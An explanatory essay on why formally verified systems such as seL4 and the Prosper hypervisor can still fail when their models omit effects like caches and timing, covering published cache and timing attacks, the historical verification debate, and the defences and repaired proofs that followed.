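# Formally verified systems undermined by effects their models left out

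## What a proof about a computer system establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software or hardware behaves as it should. The practice is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, dated Alan Turing's correctness proof for a small program to 1948. For decades people could verify only small programs, because the proofs are long and tedious and people make mistakes in them. Researchers have since used proof assistants to verify operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof that a person writes in a formal logic.

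Some verified systems have failed or leaked secrets even though their proofs contained no mistakes. The proof was about a mathematical description of the system, and the real machine did something the description left out. For example, it took longer to process one input than another, or a bit in its memory flipped because of activity in a neighbouring row. Some AI safety researchers now propose similar proofs for AI systems, based on a mathematical description of the outside world instead of a processor. The causes of these gaps, and whether anyone can close them, therefore matter well beyond computer security.

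### Model, property and proof

A verification result has three parts. The formal model, M, is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. For an operating system, M might be a set of states, each giving the contents of memory and the processor's registers, and rules for which state can follow which. A run is any sequence of states that obeys the rules. The property, P, is a condition on runs, such as "no program ever changes memory that it has no permission to change". The third part is a machine-checked proof that every run of M satisfies P.

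Write Runs(M) for the set of runs that M allows, and treat P as the set of acceptable runs. The proof establishes that

Runs(M) ⊆ P.

The real system, S, appears nowhere in this. Anyone who wants to conclude that S has P needs a further claim:

Runs(S) ⊆ Runs(M).

Every behaviour of the real system S that matters to the property P must be among the behaviours that the model M allows. Together with Runs(M) ⊆ P, this implies Runs(S) ⊆ P, but the proof establishes only Runs(M) ⊆ P. The inclusion about S is a modelling assumption, which the proof uses but does not establish. In practice, it consists of many smaller assumptions about chips, devices, compilers and attackers.

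The inclusion goes one way only, so M may allow many behaviors that never occur in S. If the designers do not know in which order two devices will answer, they can let the model allow both orders, and the theorem then covers both. The extra behaviors only make the proof more work. But the theorem does not apply to any run of S that M rules out. For example, if memory cells in M change only when a program writes to them, but cells in S occasionally change for other reasons, the theorem does not cover the runs in which that happens. M can still omit many details harmlessly. Kernel models usually leave out the chip's temperature, which matters only when the chip gets hot enough to compute wrongly.

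Confidentiality is harder, because no single run shows a leak. Security researchers usually state it as noninterference, the property that two runs differing only in secret data look the same to a given observer. In symbols, for all runs r and r′ of M that differ only in the secret,

O(r) = O(r′),

where O(r) is whatever the observer sees of the run r. Here it is no longer enough that M allows everything S does. Take a model that records registers and memory and has no clock. Every run of S, written down in the model's terms, may be a run that M allows, and the equation may hold for every pair. If S nevertheless needs three milliseconds when a secret bit is 0 and five when it is 1, an observer with a stopwatch can read off the bit. The machine has computed the right answer both times. The model's O was simply coarser than what the real observer sees. Noninterference therefore needs an extra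 modelling assumption: whatever lets the observer tell two real runs apart must show up in O. Put differently, the model has to include every channel (any path by which one part of a system can influence or inform another) that ends at the observer.

A detailed model of running code usually stops at the instruction set architecture (ISA), the documented processor behaviour that software may rely on. The ISA defines what each instruction does to registers and memory. It does not describe the microarchitecture beneath it, the internal machinery such as caches and predictors, which varies from chip to chip. Chip designers build the microarchitecture so that it does not change a program's results, but it does affect how long the program takes. The traces that one program leaves in the microarchitecture can also affect how long the next program takes.

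### What the seL4 developers proved

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor and keeps other programs apart. Its developers finished a proof of functional correctness in 2009: the C code does what a formal specification describes and nothing more. They have since added proofs above and below that one. In their overview of the results the seL4 developers list binary correctness, which means that the compiled machine code does what the C code does, so that users no longer have to trust the compiler. They also list integrity (a program cannot change data without authorisation), availability (it cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources) and confidentiality (it cannot learn other programs' information without authorisation). Further proofs cover setting the system up in a state that the security theorems require.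 The work extends to Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors, though not every configuration has every proof.

The theorems hold only under certain conditions. Confidentiality, a form of noninterference, holds between the domains that the kernel's domain scheduler keeps apart, not between arbitrary pairs of threads. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) add in *BP* that the theorem applies only if users switch off the kernel's delivery of device interrupts to applications, because the kernel does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. Many users would find that a severe restriction. They put the effort for the proof at 3.5 person-years, ending in November 2012.

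The seL4 developers report finding no functional-correctness defect in about 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including boot code and code that relied on assumptions about the hardware or the compiler. This is the project's own count, and outsiders may not have looked as hard as one would like. But the code being compared belongs to one kernel and was written by one group to one standard. The difference is what one would expect if the proofs work where they apply and the remaining problems come mostly from the assumptions.

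### The published list of assumptions

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must be true for the theorems to hold on a real machine. Among other things, some unverified code must be correct. About 340 lines of assembly on Arm, and a similar amount on other architectures, handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to hardware. About 1,200 more lines boot the system, and the proof starts only after they have finished. The developers review this code by hand, and they once had a proof for an earlier version of the boot code.

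The developers also assume that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it and that it runs within its operating conditions. Their model leaves out the cache, which keeps copies of recently used memory close to the processor, and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which keeps recently used translations from the addresses programs use to locations in physical memory. The kernel has to manage both, for instance by discarding out-of-date copies. The developers assume that the assembly code does this correctly and that it has no effect on how the kernel behaves, so they can treat memory as a simple table from addresses to values.

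Virtual memory, which the kernel uses to protect itself from programs and programs from one another, belongs only partly on the list, because the developers verified the kernel's handling of it. But address translation also affects how the kernel reads and writes its own memory, and the developers justify the simple table by proving that the kernel's behaviour meets a set of conditions. The machine-checked proof does not establish that this set is complete, and they write that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

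Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. In the model, only the processor and its memory management unit access memory directly. A real device with DMA could overwrite the kernel, so the developers tell users either to do without such devices or to verify their drivers.

The last item concerns only confidentiality. For the theorem to rule out every leak, the hardware model would have to include every channel through which information could escape, and the developers write, "We know this not to be the case." The theorem covers storage channels inside the kernel, where one program leaves a value that another can read, but not timing channels. The proof is still valid, but it shows only that secrets do not leak through the channels in the model. Because the developers disclose this limit, readers know that other channels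 need to be checked separately.

Murray and van Oorschot sort assumptions roughly by who is responsible for them. Environmental assumptions are conditions that whoever deploys the system can bring about, such as disabled interrupts. Attack-model expectations concern what the adversary can do, for example that he has no clock. Domain hypotheses are supposed facts about the world that nobody on the project controls, such as hardware performing to its specification. Murray and van Oorschot see a moral hazard in attack-model expectations, since a researcher who cannot complete a proof can always assume a weaker attacker.

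### Why an attack does not refute the theorem

Murray, who had worked on the seL4 confidentiality proof, and van Oorschot argue that a proof is deductive because it uses logical rules to derive a conclusion about an abstraction from axioms. A claim that a real machine is secure is inductive, since it rests on observations of the world and further observations can overturn it. If an attacker flips bits in a verified system's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows, the theorem still holds, but the attack shows that the model was wrong to assume a memory cell changes only when something writes to it.

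A vendor could cite a true theorem about an idealised machine to deflect blame when the real machine turns out to be insecure, but that theorem is no use to a customer who wanted a secure machine. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found that Google listed over 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 along with terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project had a prominent page explaining why its proofs don't guarantee this. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told them that he needed about a person-week to understand the main seL4 correctness theorem well enough to lecture on it.

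The distinction does show auditors where to look for errors. Once code has been verified, they can largely stop reading it and examine the proof's assumptions, which they can only do by checking them against the real world. Anthony Fox and Magnus Myreen built a formal model of the ARMv7 ISA and tested it extensively against real Arm processors. The seL4 developers likewise run hundreds of tests on every code change, some of them aimed at machine interfaces, such as caching, that are assumed to work correctly in the proof. Such tests support the inclusion Runs(S) ⊆ Runs(M) but never establish it. Paulson (2025) points out in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that computers are also harder to test than most machines. A driver who has taken a car round the block can guess how it will handle a steep hill, but a computer is like a car that drives well and might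 explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

### The debate of 1979 to 1988

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, rework it and use the result. It argued that nobody would read the verification of a program, so nobody would have grounds to trust it. Proof assistants have greatly weakened that argument, since a small and well-examined program can check the proof in place of human readers. The paper also predicted that no verifier would ever return the message "VERIFIED" for a real system of any size, and seL4 is a fair counterexample.

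De Millo and colleagues made two other points that have held up better. The first is that a program's requirement starts as an informal idea and the program is formal, so some part of the step between them must be informal. The second is that a programmer who sees "VERIFIED" still does not know within what limits the program will work, or what happens beyond them. They feared that designers who believed in the proof would remove safety margins they had added to allow for what they did not know. They quoted the designers of Euclid, a language meant for verified programs, who had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because verified programs should not have any.

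Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, addressed omitted effects more directly in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). The paper begins with the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland, which on 5 October 1960 reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Nobody had verified the software, but Smith argues that a proof would not have helped, because the program had not failed in terms of its model, which did not include the moon.

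Smith distinguished a program's relation to its model from the model's relation to the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs and descriptions relate to models, but he wrote that there was no theory of how models relate to the world. He wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", because a proof compares two formal objects, a program and a specification, that share one model. He argued that simulation has the same limitation, because a simulation is built from the same model and so tests only how the program relates to that model.

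Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argued that deduction can verify an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not a program, which is a causal model of that structure and has effects in a physical machine. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". The replies were furious. One letter to the journal, headed *Editorial Process Verification*, accused Fetzer of inventing the goal he attacked, since verifiers did not claim to provide an absolute guarantee. Paulson, who created the proof assistant that the seL4 team uses, thinks the argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing. He notes that theorems of physics are also about models, and people use them to predict the world with great success.

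Paulson seems right about Fetzer's conclusion, but Murray and van Oorschot, who do not oppose verification, defended much the same premise as Fetzer's thirty years later. They, however, take it as a reason to examine the assumptions.

### What counts as an omitted effect

A verified system can fail for reasons unrelated to its model. The proof checker might be faulty and have accepted a proof that M has P when it doesn't. The seL4 developers consider this very unlikely for Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant behind most of their work, because it keeps the code that users have to trust small and a separate program can recheck its proofs. They make somewhat weaker claims for two of the automatic tools that link the C code to the binary. They advise people who worry about the proof to worry first about the hardware and the unverified code.

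The specification might be wrong. Smith imagines a program that has to split a number C into factors, with the specification that A × B = C. Somebody proves the program correct, gives it 14, and gets back 1 and 14. The model, proof and machine have no faults, but the specification was not what anyone wanted. If the programmer rules out the number 1, the program can still return −1 and −14.

A bug may also be in code that nobody verified, such as seL4's boot code. Such a bug is an ordinary programming error, and extending the proof to that code would catch it.

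An omitted effect is something the real system does that the formal model cannot represent. It can make a system misbehave even when the proof is valid, every line of code is verified, and the specification is what everybody wanted as far as it goes. *Guarantees in Software Security* (Böhme, 2024), a survey of why secure-looking systems fall to attackers, makes similar distinctions, separating properties nobody thought to require, badly formalised properties, false assumptions, and details lost through abstraction. These categories can overlap. A missing clock can count as a gap in the model or as a badly formalised notion of secrecy, and the choice matters little. It is more useful to distinguish omitted effects from false statements. Böhme mentions a false axiom in CompCert, a verified C compiler, that meant a compiled program could compute something other than what its source code called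 for. The model could represent the relevant facts, but the axiom misstated them.

The harm an omission does depends a good deal on whether people know about it. seL4's developers state openly that their proof excludes timing and misbehaving DMA devices. A user who knows this can leave out the network card or keep untrusted programs off the machine, and still benefit from the proof.

Sometimes the model includes part of the system but idealises it. Murray and van Oorschot describe a proof by Khakpour, Schwarz and Dam that programs on an ARMv7 processor cannot leak information to one another through registers and memory. Arm's manual declares some results UNKNOWN, which means that a chip may return any value, and a different one each time. The formal model instead always returns the same unspecified constant. Real processors therefore have runs that the model forbids, so the inclusion Runs(S)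 ⊆ Runs(M) fails. Murray and van Oorschot judge this harmless for the property being proved, because the manual also forbids UNKNOWN values from revealing anything that a program could not otherwise read. But the model would also let someone "prove" that an instruction always returns the same UNKNOWN value, which the manual does not guarantee. A model that could return any value each time would have been more accurate. To notice the discrepancy, a reader has to go carefully through about 7,000 lines of definitions.

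The worst omissions from a model are the unstated ones, because nobody knows to check for them. When the seL4 team wrote up the confidentiality theorem, they warned that it might miss storage that the kernel never reads. If someone moved the kernel to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them when switching between partitions, the proof might still go through despite an obvious leak. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a leak on ARMv6, the platform for which the team had verified seL4. These processors have an exclusive monitor, which records whether a program has begun a certain kind of protected memory access. The kernel did not clear this record when it switched threads, so one thread could in principle set it and another could detect the setting. The kernel itself never used the monitor, so the hardware model left it out.

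This flaw qualifies the project's clean record, because the confidentiality theorem was true even though the kernel lacked a step it needed for confidentiality. The team then used Fox and Myreen's ISA model, which does include the monitor, to prove which pieces of state the kernel has to clear. This was much better than rereading the manual, but it could find only state that the ISA model contains, which excludes a processor's caches because they belong to the microarchitecture.

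## A verified hypervisor broken through its cache

Lyons found a leak in seL4 that a program could in principle exploit. In 2016 four researchers at KTH in Stockholm went further and took over a running machine whose memory isolation three of them had proved. Their target was Prosper, a hypervisor, which is a small program that runs beneath an operating system and confines it to its own part of memory. Prosper's formal model had no cache, and the attack described in *Cache Storage Channels* (Guanciale, Dam and colleagues, 2016) exploited the cache. Nemati (2017) collects the proof, the attack and the repair in a doctoral thesis, *Secure System Virtualization*, and concedes that the attack "invalidates the verification" of software proved secure on a model without caches.

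### How a cache works

Main memory is slow compared with a processor, so chip designers put a small, fast memory between the two. This cache holds copies of recently used data in fixed-size blocks called lines. If the processor reads an address whose line is in the cache (a hit), it gets the cached copy. Otherwise (a miss), the hardware fetches the line from memory and keeps a copy, often evicting an older line to make room.

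On a write, many caches update only their own copy and mark the line as dirty, meaning that memory is out of date. The hardware copies a dirty line back to memory before evicting it, but discards a clean line because it should already match memory. As long as every access goes through the cache, each read returns the last value written, so a program cannot tell from the values it reads that there is a cache.

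Some memory accesses have to bypass the cache. For example, a network card's control registers have memory addresses, and a processor that read an old cached copy of a register would miss any changes the card had made to it. Operating systems therefore mark each page of addresses as cacheable or uncacheable in the page tables, which also translate programs' virtual addresses into physical locations. An operating system can give one physical location two virtual addresses, called aliases, and mark one cacheable and the other uncacheable.

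### What the proof claimed

Nemati, Guanciale and Dam wanted to run an untrusted Linux alongside security-critical programs on an ARMv7 processor, a type common in embedded devices (*Trustworthy Virtualization of the ARMv7 Memory Subsystem*, 2015). Linux has to manage its own page tables, but if it could write anything to a page table in use, it could give itself access to the hypervisor's memory.

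Prosper lets Linux build a new page table in its own memory and then submit it to the hypervisor for approval. The hypervisor first makes sure that Linux no longer has any writable alias for the blocks that hold the table. It then reads every entry and rejects the table if any entry would let Linux reach memory outside its share or write to a page table. Once the hypervisor accepts a table, Linux can change it only through further requests. The table stays where Linux put it, which saves time and memory.

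Nemati and colleagues proved four theorems about this design in the proof assistant HOL4. All four are about states that satisfy an invariant, a list of conditions such as "every page table in use has passed the checks".

- Every step from such a state leads to another such state.
- No instruction that Linux executes changes how the processor translates addresses.
- No instruction that Linux executes changes memory outside Linux's share.
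- The result of a step, as far as Linux can see it, depends only on memory and registers that Linux may access.

The proof did not assume that Linux would behave well. It allowed for an attacker who had taken over Linux completely and could execute any instruction open to unprivileged code. Verification also improved the hypervisor by exposing bugs. *Secure System Virtualization* lists arithmetic overflows, missing checks for page tables that refer to themselves, and a buffer overflow among them. The researchers had verified the machine code of only one hypervisor call, but the attack worked against the design they had proved correct and did not depend on a bug in the unverified code.

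### Why a model without caches seemed harmless

The processor model was an extension of the well-tested one by Fox and Myreen, to which the KTH group had added address translation. In it, memory is a single function from addresses to bytes,

mem : {0, …, 2³² − 1} → {0, …, 255}.

The formal model leaves out the cache, so each physical address has exactly one value, and a read returns it. A program that follows the usual conventions sees the same behavior on a machine with a cache, so the omission seemed to affect only timing. The theorems did not cover timing because the researchers had deliberately excluded timing channels.

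Other verification projects had made the same simplification. seL4's published assumptions include correct cache management, and *Secure System Virtualization* lists the hypervisor mCertiKOS and the Ironclad software stack among systems verified without modelling a cache. The Verisoft-XT project, however, which set out to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor, used a model in which caches become visible when software accesses the same location in both cacheable and uncacheable mode. The project later replaced Hyper-V with an idealised hypervisor on a much simpler processor.

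### The attack, step by step

Suppose 0 stands for a harmless page-table entry and 1 stands for an entry that would give Linux write access to the hypervisor's memory. Linux has two virtual addresses for the physical location where the entry will go, one cacheable and one uncacheable. The hypervisor always reads through the cache.

| Step | Copy in cache | Value in memory | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
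| Linux writes 0 through the uncacheable alias | none | 0 | The write goes straight to memory |
| A read through a cacheable alias | 0, clean | 0 | The cache fills from memory |
| Linux writes 1 through the uncacheable alias | 0, clean | 1 | Memory changes and the copy does not |
| Linux gives up its access, and the hypervisor checks the entry | 0, clean | 1 | The hypervisor reads 0 and accepts |
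| The hardware evicts the line | none | 1 | The line is clean, so nothing goes back to memory |
| The processor uses the entry to translate an address | 1, clean | 1 | The processor reads 1 and obeys it |

This is a time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack, in which the attacker gets a harmless value past the check and has a different one in place when the system uses it. The standard defence is to remove the attacker's write access before checking. Prosper did this, and the proof covered it. But Linux had already made its last write before the check began, and the eviction after the check changed the value the system used. Guanciale and colleagues point out that the attacker needs neither a second processor running at the same time nor an alias that survives the handover.

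The attack ran on a BeagleBoard, a small development board with an ARMv7 processor. After the hypervisor had approved and activated the page table, Linux took complete control of the machine.

The group had also verified a monitor, running in a separate partition, that allowed Linux to execute only code with a valid signature. The monitor had inherited Prosper's isolation guarantees, so it lost them too. An attacker could also use the same trick against the monitor directly, by keeping a signed program in the cache and malware in the memory behind it.

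### Reading secrets without a clock

The attacker can use the same mismatch to spy on another program. He again leaves 0 in a clean cache line and 1 in memory behind it, and calls a service that handles a secret. He then reads the location through the cacheable alias. If he gets 0, his line is still in the cache; if he gets 1, the service pushed it out by using data that competes for the same place in the cache. By preparing many lines, he can learn roughly which addresses the service used.

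Guanciale and colleagues tried this on a Raspberry Pi 2, against an encryption service in TrustZone, Arm's hardware partition for keeping sensitive code away from the ordinary operating system. The service used AES, a standard cipher, with precomputed lookup tables. In the cipher's last round, it computed each byte of output as

c[j] = K[j] ⊕ T[s[j]],

where K is the key for that round, T is a lookup table, s is the internal state and ⊕ combines two bytes bit by bit. The attacker sees c. If he also learns that the service never touched a certain part of T, he can rule out every value of K[j] that would have required an entry from that part. Each encryption rules out more values. The researchers recovered the full 128-bit key after 850 encryptions.

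The paper's third experiment targeted the secret exponent in a modular exponentiation, a basic operation in public-key cryptography. The textbook method goes through the exponent bit by bit, squaring an intermediate result for each bit and doing an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. Anyone who can follow which code runs can therefore read off the exponent.

The researchers also found a way to use the separate instruction cache on these processors. A program can overwrite some of its own instructions in memory while the old ones remain in the instruction cache. When it later runs them, it executes the old version if that is still cached and the new version if another program's code has displaced it. By checking which version ran, the attacker can learn which cache lines the victim's code has used.

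### Why this damages the proof more than a timing leak does

Attackers had known for years that caches leak information through timing, since a hit is faster than a miss. A timing leak breaks confidentiality, but each read still returns the value the model predicts. Proofs that a program computes the right result, or that an attacker cannot overwrite protected memory, therefore still apply.

In the attack on Prosper, the hypervisor reads 0 from a location to which Linux last wrote 1. A model with one value per address has no such run, so the inclusion Runs(S) ⊆ Runs(M) fails for reads and writes, the operations the model was meant to describe. The proof also depends on the assumption that an unprivileged instruction can change memory only where the attacker may write. On the real chip, Linux can change an entry the processor finds in a page table it has no permission to write, by reading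 enough other data to evict the old line from the cache. This changes address translation, so the second theorem no longer describes the machine, and neither does the third, that Linux cannot modify protected memory.

The cache acts as a storage channel, which is also easier for an attacker to use than a timing channel. The attacker distinguishes a 0 from a 1 instead of averaging many noisy measurements, and can do so without a clock.

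### "Unpredictable" behaviour in processor manuals

Arm had documented the problem. Its manuals called the result of mixing cacheable and uncacheable aliases "unpredictable", and Guanciale and colleagues summarised the advice to programmers as "do not do this". Arm also had a term, "unexpected cache hit", for a cache holding a copy of a location marked uncacheable. The cache may ignore that copy and go to memory, which is how Linux's second write left the old value in the cache.

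When a manual calls a behavior "unpredictable", programmers should not rely on any particular result, and chip makers may implement it as they like. A given chip may still behave consistently, so an attacker can buy the same board as the victim, find out what it does, and use that. But someone building a formal model from the manual has no rule to write down for that behavior. If they leave it out because no sensible program would trigger it, the proof does not cover an attacker who triggers it on purpose.

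To treat such a case soundly, either the model must allow any outcome or the proof must show that the software never lets the case arise. The KTH group had taken the second approach with other behaviour that Arm called unpredictable. During verification, the group found that an early design of Prosper accepted some requests that would have put the processor's address translation into an unpredictable state, and fixed this. It could not rule out mismatched aliases in the same way because its model had no cache.

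Nemati also blames the manuals, which mix prose with pseudocode and leave some effects unspecified. He and his colleagues had to translate them by hand. Arm has since published machine-readable specifications, which should reduce copying errors but would not help much where the specification still permits any behavior.

### Repairing the hypervisor and its proof

The simplest defence is to empty the whole cache before the hypervisor reads anything Linux has prepared, so that its check reads what is really in memory. In their talk on the paper, Guanciale and colleagues gave rounded overheads of 8x for this and 0.2x for flushing only the locations in question. Protecting the secrets of a service such as AES also had a high overhead, about 5x for code whose memory accesses do not depend on the secret and 6x for keeping the secret-dependent data out of the cache. Hardware could remove the cause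 by not ignoring unexpected cache hits. Some Intel-compatible processors already check their caches on uncached accesses and seem to be immune.

For Prosper, the group chose a defence with less overhead. Linux must now put its page tables in a reserved region of memory, and the hypervisor blocks any uncacheable alias to that region. This required changing 45 lines of the hypervisor and adding 35 to Linux, and it slowed the benchmarks by at most 1 per cent.

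The researchers then rebuilt the proof on a model with separate caches for data and instructions. In this model, a physical address can have two values at once: the one a read through the cache would return now, and the one it would return after the hardware discarded all clean lines. An address is coherent if the two values are equal. During the attack they were 0 and 1, so the address was not coherent.

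The group could not prove that the machine with caches always behaves like the one without, because an attacker's code can make the attacker's own memory incoherent at any time. They split the claim in two instead. For Linux, they proved that no unprivileged step can change the hypervisor's memory, the page tables or the control registers, either directly or through an eviction. For the hypervisor, they proved that its code does the same thing on both models, provided that everything it reads is coherent. Earlier results about that code therefore carry over to the model with caches. The extra conditions on the code can be checked on the old model, so existing analysis tools still work even though they don't model caches.

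The general framework took about three person-months. It includes roughly 10,000 lines of HOL4 for the hardware model and its verification, 2,500 for the integrity proof and 2,000 for the countermeasures. Updating the proof of Prosper's design took another 2,000 lines. The result is weaker than the original claim in some respects. According to *Secure System Virtualization*, the hypervisor's part of the confidentiality argument was still mainly on paper, and nobody had verified the machine code of the repaired version. The hardware model has one processor core with a single level of cache and still leaves out timing.

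The new model also introduces the assumption that an attacker can make memory incoherent only by writing through an uncacheable alias. For a chip with other instructions that bypass or invalidate the cache, the model would have to be extended to include them. Another assumption is that flushing a line removes it, but other researchers have found processors on which flushing leaves some instruction-cache channels open.

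## Timing channels

The repaired model of Prosper still has no clock, and neither does the model behind seL4's confidentiality theorem, so either system may have timing channels. A few lines of correct code can create such a channel, which conveys information through the timing of events rather than through any value that a program reads.

### A comparison that stops early

Suppose a device holds an 8-byte secret and unlocks for anyone who sends the same eight bytes. Its code compares the two strings from left to right and stops at the first byte that differs. An attacker who learns only whether the device unlocked may have to try all 256⁸ possible strings, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

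An attacker who can time the code needs far fewer guesses. He sends 256 guesses that differ only in the first byte. For 255 of them the code stops after one comparison, and for the other it goes on to the second byte and takes slightly longer. He keeps the byte that took longer and repeats the process for the next position, so he needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses for all eight bytes. Real measurements are noisy, so he will have to repeat each guess, but even a million repetitions of each would total only about two billion attempts.

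The code has no bug, since it accepts the right string and rejects every other. In a formal model that records only the device's answer, a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong. A real observer can also measure the response time t, which grows with the number of leading bytes that the guess shares with the secret. Because the model leaves out t, nobody can use it to state or prove that t does not depend on the secret, and no failed proof will draw attention to the leak.

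Programmers fix this particular leak by comparing all eight bytes every time, collecting any differences and looking at the result once at the end.

### Lampson's covert channels and Kocher's attack

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that the program did not pass the data on. Even with its files and messages blocked, the program could use the disk heavily to send a 1 and lightly to send a 0, and a second program on the same computer could read the bits from changes in its own speed. Lampson called such a path, which was not intended for communication, a covert channel. Security researchers call it a side channel if an attacker can use it to learn secrets from a program that is not colluding.

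Kocher (1996) turned timing into a practical attack on cryptography in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*. The attack targets modular exponentiation, which does an extra multiplication for each 1 bit in the secret exponent. The attacker times many operations on inputs he knows. If he already has the first few bits of the exponent, he can simulate the computation that far and predict how long the next multiplication would take for each input. He then subtracts these predictions from the measured times, which makes the times vary less if the next bit is 1 and more if it is 0, because then the multiplication never happened. As in the 8-byte example, he recovers the secret one piece at a time, so the work grows with the secret's length and not with the number of possible secrets.

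### How much seL4 leaked

seL4's information-flow proof of 2013 covered 8,830 lines of C and excluded the fine-grained timing of the hardware. Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014), in *The Last Mile*, considered proofs about timing in a whole operating system out of reach at the time, so they measured the leaks instead. They collected about 2,000 hours of observations over a year, on six processors.

In the main experiment, a sender and a receiver took turns on one processor core and shared no memory. The sender touched some number of cache lines, which evicted the receiver's data. The receiver then worked through a large array and counted the lines it read in a fixed time. The more lines the sender had evicted, the lower the count. The receiver measured the time using seL4's scheduler, which switched threads every millisecond and so unintentionally provided a precise clock.

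Cock and colleagues used the counts to estimate how likely each observation was for each message. From these probabilities they estimated the channel's Shannon capacity, the most information an observation can carry on average. On a Samsung Exynos4412, an Arm chip from 2012, the capacity was 7 bits per observation. The receiver could make 333 observations a second, so the channel could carry roughly 2,300 bits a second.

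A timing channel exists when the receiver has two clocks and the sender can change the speed of one relative to the other. A program's own progress counts as a clock. The researchers tried two defences based on this. Instruction-based scheduling switches threads after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time, so the scheduler no longer provides an independent clock. Cache colouring stops the sender from affecting the receiver's speed. An address determines which part of the cache its data can occupy, so the operating system can give each program only memory that maps to a separate part of the cache.

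| Processor and release year | No defence | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache colouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freescale iMX.31, 2005 | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| Intel E6550, 2007 | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| TI DM3730, 2010 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Samsung Exynos4412, 2012 | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

The figures are in bits per second. The defences worked well on the simple processors and worse on the complex ones. Instruction-based scheduling failed on the Exynos because the interrupt that should have stopped the receiver after exactly 100,000 instructions arrived late. The delay depended on how often the program was waiting for memory, which the sender could influence. With cache colouring, the two programs still competed for the translation lookaside buffer. Flushing it at every switch reduced the leak only from 27 to 25 bits a second, and the researchers could not find the source of the rest.

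At 25 bits a second, a program trying to leak a 1,024-bit key could in theory send it in a little over 40 seconds. An innocent victim would usually leak much less. Still, these channels remained on a kernel with a proof of confidentiality after people who knew it well had spent a year trying to close them. They also found a new channel on one Arm chip, where the hardware's cycle counter seemed to miss a cycle each time the processor guessed a branch wrongly. This leaked a further 1,100 bits a second.

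### Partition, flush and pad

Operating systems already keep each program's memory separate. In *Time Protection* (2018), Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom and colleagues proposed that operating systems should also prevent programs from affecting how fast other programs run.

The operating system can partition the large outer caches by colouring because they use physical addresses, which it assigns. The small caches, branch predictors and address-translation buffers inside a core use virtual addresses, which programs choose, so the operating system has to flush them instead, returning them to a fixed state whenever it switches from one security domain (a group of programs that may share secrets) to another. But a flush takes longer if the outgoing program has left many dirty cache lines, so the program could send a message by changing how long the flush takes. The system therefore pads the switch to a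 fixed duration that is long enough for the worst case.

The kernel needs partitioning as well, because its own code passes through the cache. Ge and colleagues gave each domain a separate copy of the kernel. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) repeated the test of this measure in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*. One program either made a certain system call or did nothing, and another then timed the same call. With a shared kernel, each observation carried 0.0096 bits of information about what the first program had done. With separate copies, it carried 0.0001 bits, which is what sampling error alone would produce.

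None of this helps if two domains use the hardware at the same time. Time protection therefore requires switching off hyperthreading, which lets one core run two programs at once, or keeping all of a core's threads in one domain. It also does not cover contention on the connections between cores and memory.

### What commercial processors could not flush

Ge, Yarom and Heiser concluded in *No Security Without Time Protection* that mainstream processors do not meet the hardware requirements for this scheme and are "inherently insecure". According to Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Ge found that the x86 and Arm chips she tested had no instruction to flush many of the structures inside the core, and that software could not always switch those structures off. Software therefore could not close some channels, which ran through branch predictors and prefetchers (which load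 data that a program seems likely to need next). On x86, software could not flush the innermost cache without also flushing every other cache level, which is too slow to do at each switch.

Nils Wistoff and colleagues at ETH Zürich then added the missing operation to an open-source RISC-V core, CVA6. Their instruction, fence.t, resets everything inside the core that the ISA does not describe and then waits until a set time. According to Buckley and colleagues, it increased the size of the chip by 0.4 per cent, took no longer than flushing the innermost data cache and closed all known timing channels on that processor. So chip size and speed do not seem to be the obstacle on commercial chips. But CVA6 is much simpler than a laptop processor, and it may have channels that nobody has thought to test for.

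### Proving time protection

Buckley and colleagues reason about timing without an exact model of the microarchitecture, which manufacturers do not publish and which would be far too complicated to use in a proof. They record only the set of addresses that the kernel might touch while it works for a domain. The hardware in their model can make any sequence of reads, writes and flushes within that set. This is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows every behaviour the real system can show, and usually more.

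For secrecy, however, allowing more behaviour is not always safe. If a specification requires only that a random-number generator return an integer, an implementation that always returns the user's password meets it. Similarly, a model that allows any order of memory accesses also allows an order that encodes another domain's secret. Buckley and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the order of accesses depends only on parts of the chip's microarchitecture that the running domain may already observe.

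Their main theorem, checked in Isabelle/HOL, assumes that the kernel satisfies a slightly strengthened version of seL4's confidentiality property, touches only addresses in the running domain's partition, and flushes and pads correctly at each switch. Under these assumptions, no secret of another domain gets into any microarchitectural state that the running domain can observe, including the clock. The model therefore does not have to describe how a spy takes measurements.

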